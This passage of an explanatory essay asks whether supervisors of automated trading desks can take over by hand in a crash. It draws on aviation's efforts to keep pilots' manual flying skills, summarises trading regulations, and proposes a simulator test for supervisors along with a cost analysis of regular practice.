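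Some evidence from workplaces is encouraging. *What should I do now* describes two field studies in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality, and afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people did short teamwork exercises on the job and then used those skills more. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a review of research on complex skills, reports that even minor refreshers have an effect, and that experienced and motivated people tend to keep a skill longer.

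### What aviation did

In 2013 the FAA, America's aviation regulator, issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, to get pilots to practise flying by hand more. The agency had seen an increase in manual handling errors in flight data and encouraged airlines to include it in both training and ordinary flights, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. Such alerts recommend action but do not require it.

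Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had not checked whether airlines were following its recommendation or whether pilots were flying more by hand, according to 50skyshades' *FAA failing to ensure airline pilots retain flying skills, report shows*. New rules from 2013 gave airlines until 2019 to improve their training in manual flying, but the FAA was still working on guidance about how to do it. The auditors also concluded that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing pilots' manual skills, according to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016). They interviewed managers at only nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). That is a small sample for judging airlines' training, but its size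 matters less for the finding that the FAA had not checked.

In a follow-up alert, the FAA asked airlines to reinforce its hand-flying advice in proficiency checks as well as in training. It also drew up the *SAFO Survey for Training*, a 20-minute questionnaire to ask 324 operators how they had responded to one of its alerts. The answers would not show whether their pilots flew any better.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular of recommended practices, is more detailed. As quoted by bLizZuE in *AC 120-123*, a post on a pilots' forum, it encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps whole flights. It also suggests flying with different aids switched off, including the flight director, as Casner and colleagues had recommended.

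No known study shows that the alerts or the circular improved pilots' flying. Ebbatson and the German researchers found that pilots who fly more by hand fly more precisely, but nobody had assigned those pilots to practise. An airline that changed its policy could compare its pilots' simulator results from before and after the change, preferably alongside results from a similar airline that kept its policy the same.

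Pilots can practice landing by hand on flights they would be making anyway. A trader could similarly quote one quiet share by hand for an hour a week, with a small limit. This would keep the trader used to the order screen and to making a price, but a quiet hour would give little practice for a crash.

### What trading rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms to have staff who can manage and stop algorithms, but not staff who can trade by hand. A firm may choose another way to deal with the orders and positions left after a failure.

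A firm must train staff to use whatever back-up arrangement it chooses, and must review and test that arrangement every year. The plan has to cover a range of failures, including the loss of systems, staff, outside suppliers or data centres. A firm that names hand trading as its back-up therefore seems obliged to train people for it and test it, even though no rule required the firm to choose hand trading.

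The stress tests in RTS 6 mostly test machines. Once a year, a firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. No test in the regulation requires a person to establish a position or sell it under time pressure. The closest requirement to one about hand trading is that staff involved in submitting orders be trained in the order systems and in market abuse, and a trader could complete that training without learning how to judge a price.

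British banks must also take account of SS5/18, a statement from their supervisor, the PRA (2018), which is part of the Bank of England. It covers spot currency trading as well as regulated markets. The PRA expects traders to understand algorithms, exchanges and market liquidity before they trade electronically. It expects banks to have kill switches that a person must reset before trading restarts, and to check periodically how fast the switches work. Banks must also plan for a fault that stops their trading and leaves them unable to meet their obligations. The PRA does not ask them to have staff who could meet those obligations by hand.

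The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms found that some tested their algorithms on data from past periods of market stress, and a few quickly added new episodes as they occurred. The FCA considered this good practice, but the review created no new requirements. It did not mention any firm that put its traders through the same episodes, and it did not discuss hand trading.

Falling back on hand trading may also leave a firm with fewer safeguards. ESMA says firms do not have to apply the order checks in RTS 6 to trading that involves no algorithm, although it expects them to have some protection against mistaken orders. A firm whose back-up plan involves hand trading should make sure that its manual order screen would stop an order with an extra zero.

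### A test with the algorithm switched off

To test whether its supervisors can take over, a firm could replay a past crisis, such as the morning of 24 August 2015, in a simulator. It would need to change the names and rescale the prices so that nobody remembers which shares recovered. Supervisors would run their usual program through several sessions. In one session, the examiner would switch off the program and its estimates of each share's value without warning.

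The supervisors would keep live market data, a manual order screen, the broker's records and a phone line to a colleague. They would all have the same limits and permissions, so nobody could do badly for lack of authority.

Recorded prices do not respond to a supervisor's trades, even if the supervisor sells 50,000 shares in a minute when only 20,000 actually traded. The simulator therefore needs a rule for how far each sale pushes the price down, which the firm could estimate from its own past orders. If the rule underestimates this effect, the test will reward people for selling everything at once.

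This test measures how long a supervisor takes to work out the desk's true position. Before switching off the program, the examiner hides some trade confirmations, so that the screen shows, for example, 130,000 shares when the desk owns 100,000. The clock stops when the supervisor gives the right number. Supervisors who start selling based on a wrong number should lose points, or the test will favour quick guesses.

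**Pricing error.** Every 30 seconds, the simulator takes the midpoint between the supervisor's buying and selling prices and compares it with the current market price and the average price half an hour later. Suppose a share falls from $60 to $45 and is back at $58 half an hour later. A supervisor who copies the screen and quotes around $45 matches the current price but misses the later one by $13. One who quotes around $55 misses the current price by $10 but the later one by only $3, which may be a sign of market feel. The firm should also use crises in which prices did not recover, because otherwise anyone who always expects a rebound would score well. It should record spreads too, because an offer to buy at $40 and sell at $70 also has a midpoint of $55 but is too wide to be of much use.

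**Loss while winding down.** The 100,000 shares were worth $50 each when the program stopped, or $5 million in total. If the supervisor sells them for an average of $48.90, the loss is $110,000. To judge that result, the firm can run the same replay with a simple program that sells equal amounts every minute for an hour. If the simple program averages $48.70, it loses $130,000, so the supervisor did $20,000 better. In another crisis, the supervisor might do $20,000 worse. A supervisor who does no better than the simple program on average may have skill, but the firm would do just as well with the simple program as a back-up.

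The simulator measures how many instruments the supervisor is covering by counting the shares for which the supervisor has quotes less than 30 seconds old. It should count only quotes with a reasonable price and spread, because a supervisor could otherwise score well by entering 20 careless quotes.

### Who should take the test

The firm should test everyone before offering any training, since a test after a refresher mostly measures how well people relearn. It could then randomly choose half the veterans and half the recruits to practise for an hour a month. Six months later, everybody would take the test again with a different crisis. Traders who still work by hand every day should also take it, as a benchmark for someone in full practice.

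| What the firm might find | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Recruits start well behind veterans, but those who practise catch up | Recruits never learned the skill but can still do so |
| Veterans start behind daily hand traders, but those who practise catch up | Veterans' skill has faded, and practice restores it |
| Everyone does badly, including daily hand traders | The task is too fast or too large for people |
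| Supervisors do as well as daily hand traders from the start | Supervising has not cost them much skill |

Even a clear result would leave some doubt. Veterans might do worse than daily hand traders because the best hand traders never became supervisors. The first test is also practice, as Frank and Kluge's skill test was, so supervisors who get no training may still improve a little. That would make regular practice look less useful than it is.

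Few firms have enough people for a proper experiment. A firm would need about 25 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between them (0.8 standard deviations). Several firms could pool their results, though they might not want rivals to see them. A desk with ten supervisors could still learn something useful, such as that none of them can find the true position within ten minutes.

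A simulator also can't make people afraid of losing real money, and a colleague playing the broker will probably answer the phone faster than a broker would in a crash. Good results would therefore be weaker evidence than bad ones.

### The cost of practice and the cost of leaving

Suppose ten supervisors each practise for an hour a month and their time costs $300 an hour, which comes to $36,000 a year. Running the simulator costs another $114,000, for a total of $150,000 a year. RTS 6 already requires firms to have a separate environment for testing algorithms, so some could adapt it and pay less.

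If practice gets the desk a 0.5% better price when it sells its position, it saves $100,000 on a $20 million position. The desk would need three takeovers every two years to break even. On a $200 million position, practice would save $1 million, and one takeover every six or seven years would be enough. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether practice would improve the price by 0.5% or at all.

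A firm could also rely on a broker in a crisis instead of paying for supervisors to practise. At a cent a share, a broker would charge $4,000 to sell 400,000 shares worth $50 each. If the broker would get as good a price as a practised supervisor, the firm should call the broker. But the broker may be overwhelmed that day, or clearing firms may turn clients away, as in the CME outage. A firm with large positions might reasonably pay for both practice and a broker.

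Practising how to work out the true position makes sense for almost any firm, whichever back-up it chooses. The exercise needs little more than a set of records with some mistakes in them.

Practising to quote by hand is much harder to justify. Suppose a desk makes $200,000 a day from 400 stocks, and its program is down for half a day. Leaving the market costs it $100,000. If supervisors can quote 20 of the stocks by hand and earn the usual profit on them, they save $5,000. In a crisis, wide spreads might raise that to $50,000, but overpaying by a dollar on 50,000 shares would lose all of it.

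That calculation ignores the harm to everyone else when many firms leave the market at once. A firm that stays pays for the practice and takes the risk, while much of the benefit goes to others. If regulators or exchanges want people who can quote by hand in a crash, they will probably have to pay for them or require firms to have them. The New York Stock Exchange's daily auctions partly met this need by giving market makers regular practice that also earned them money.
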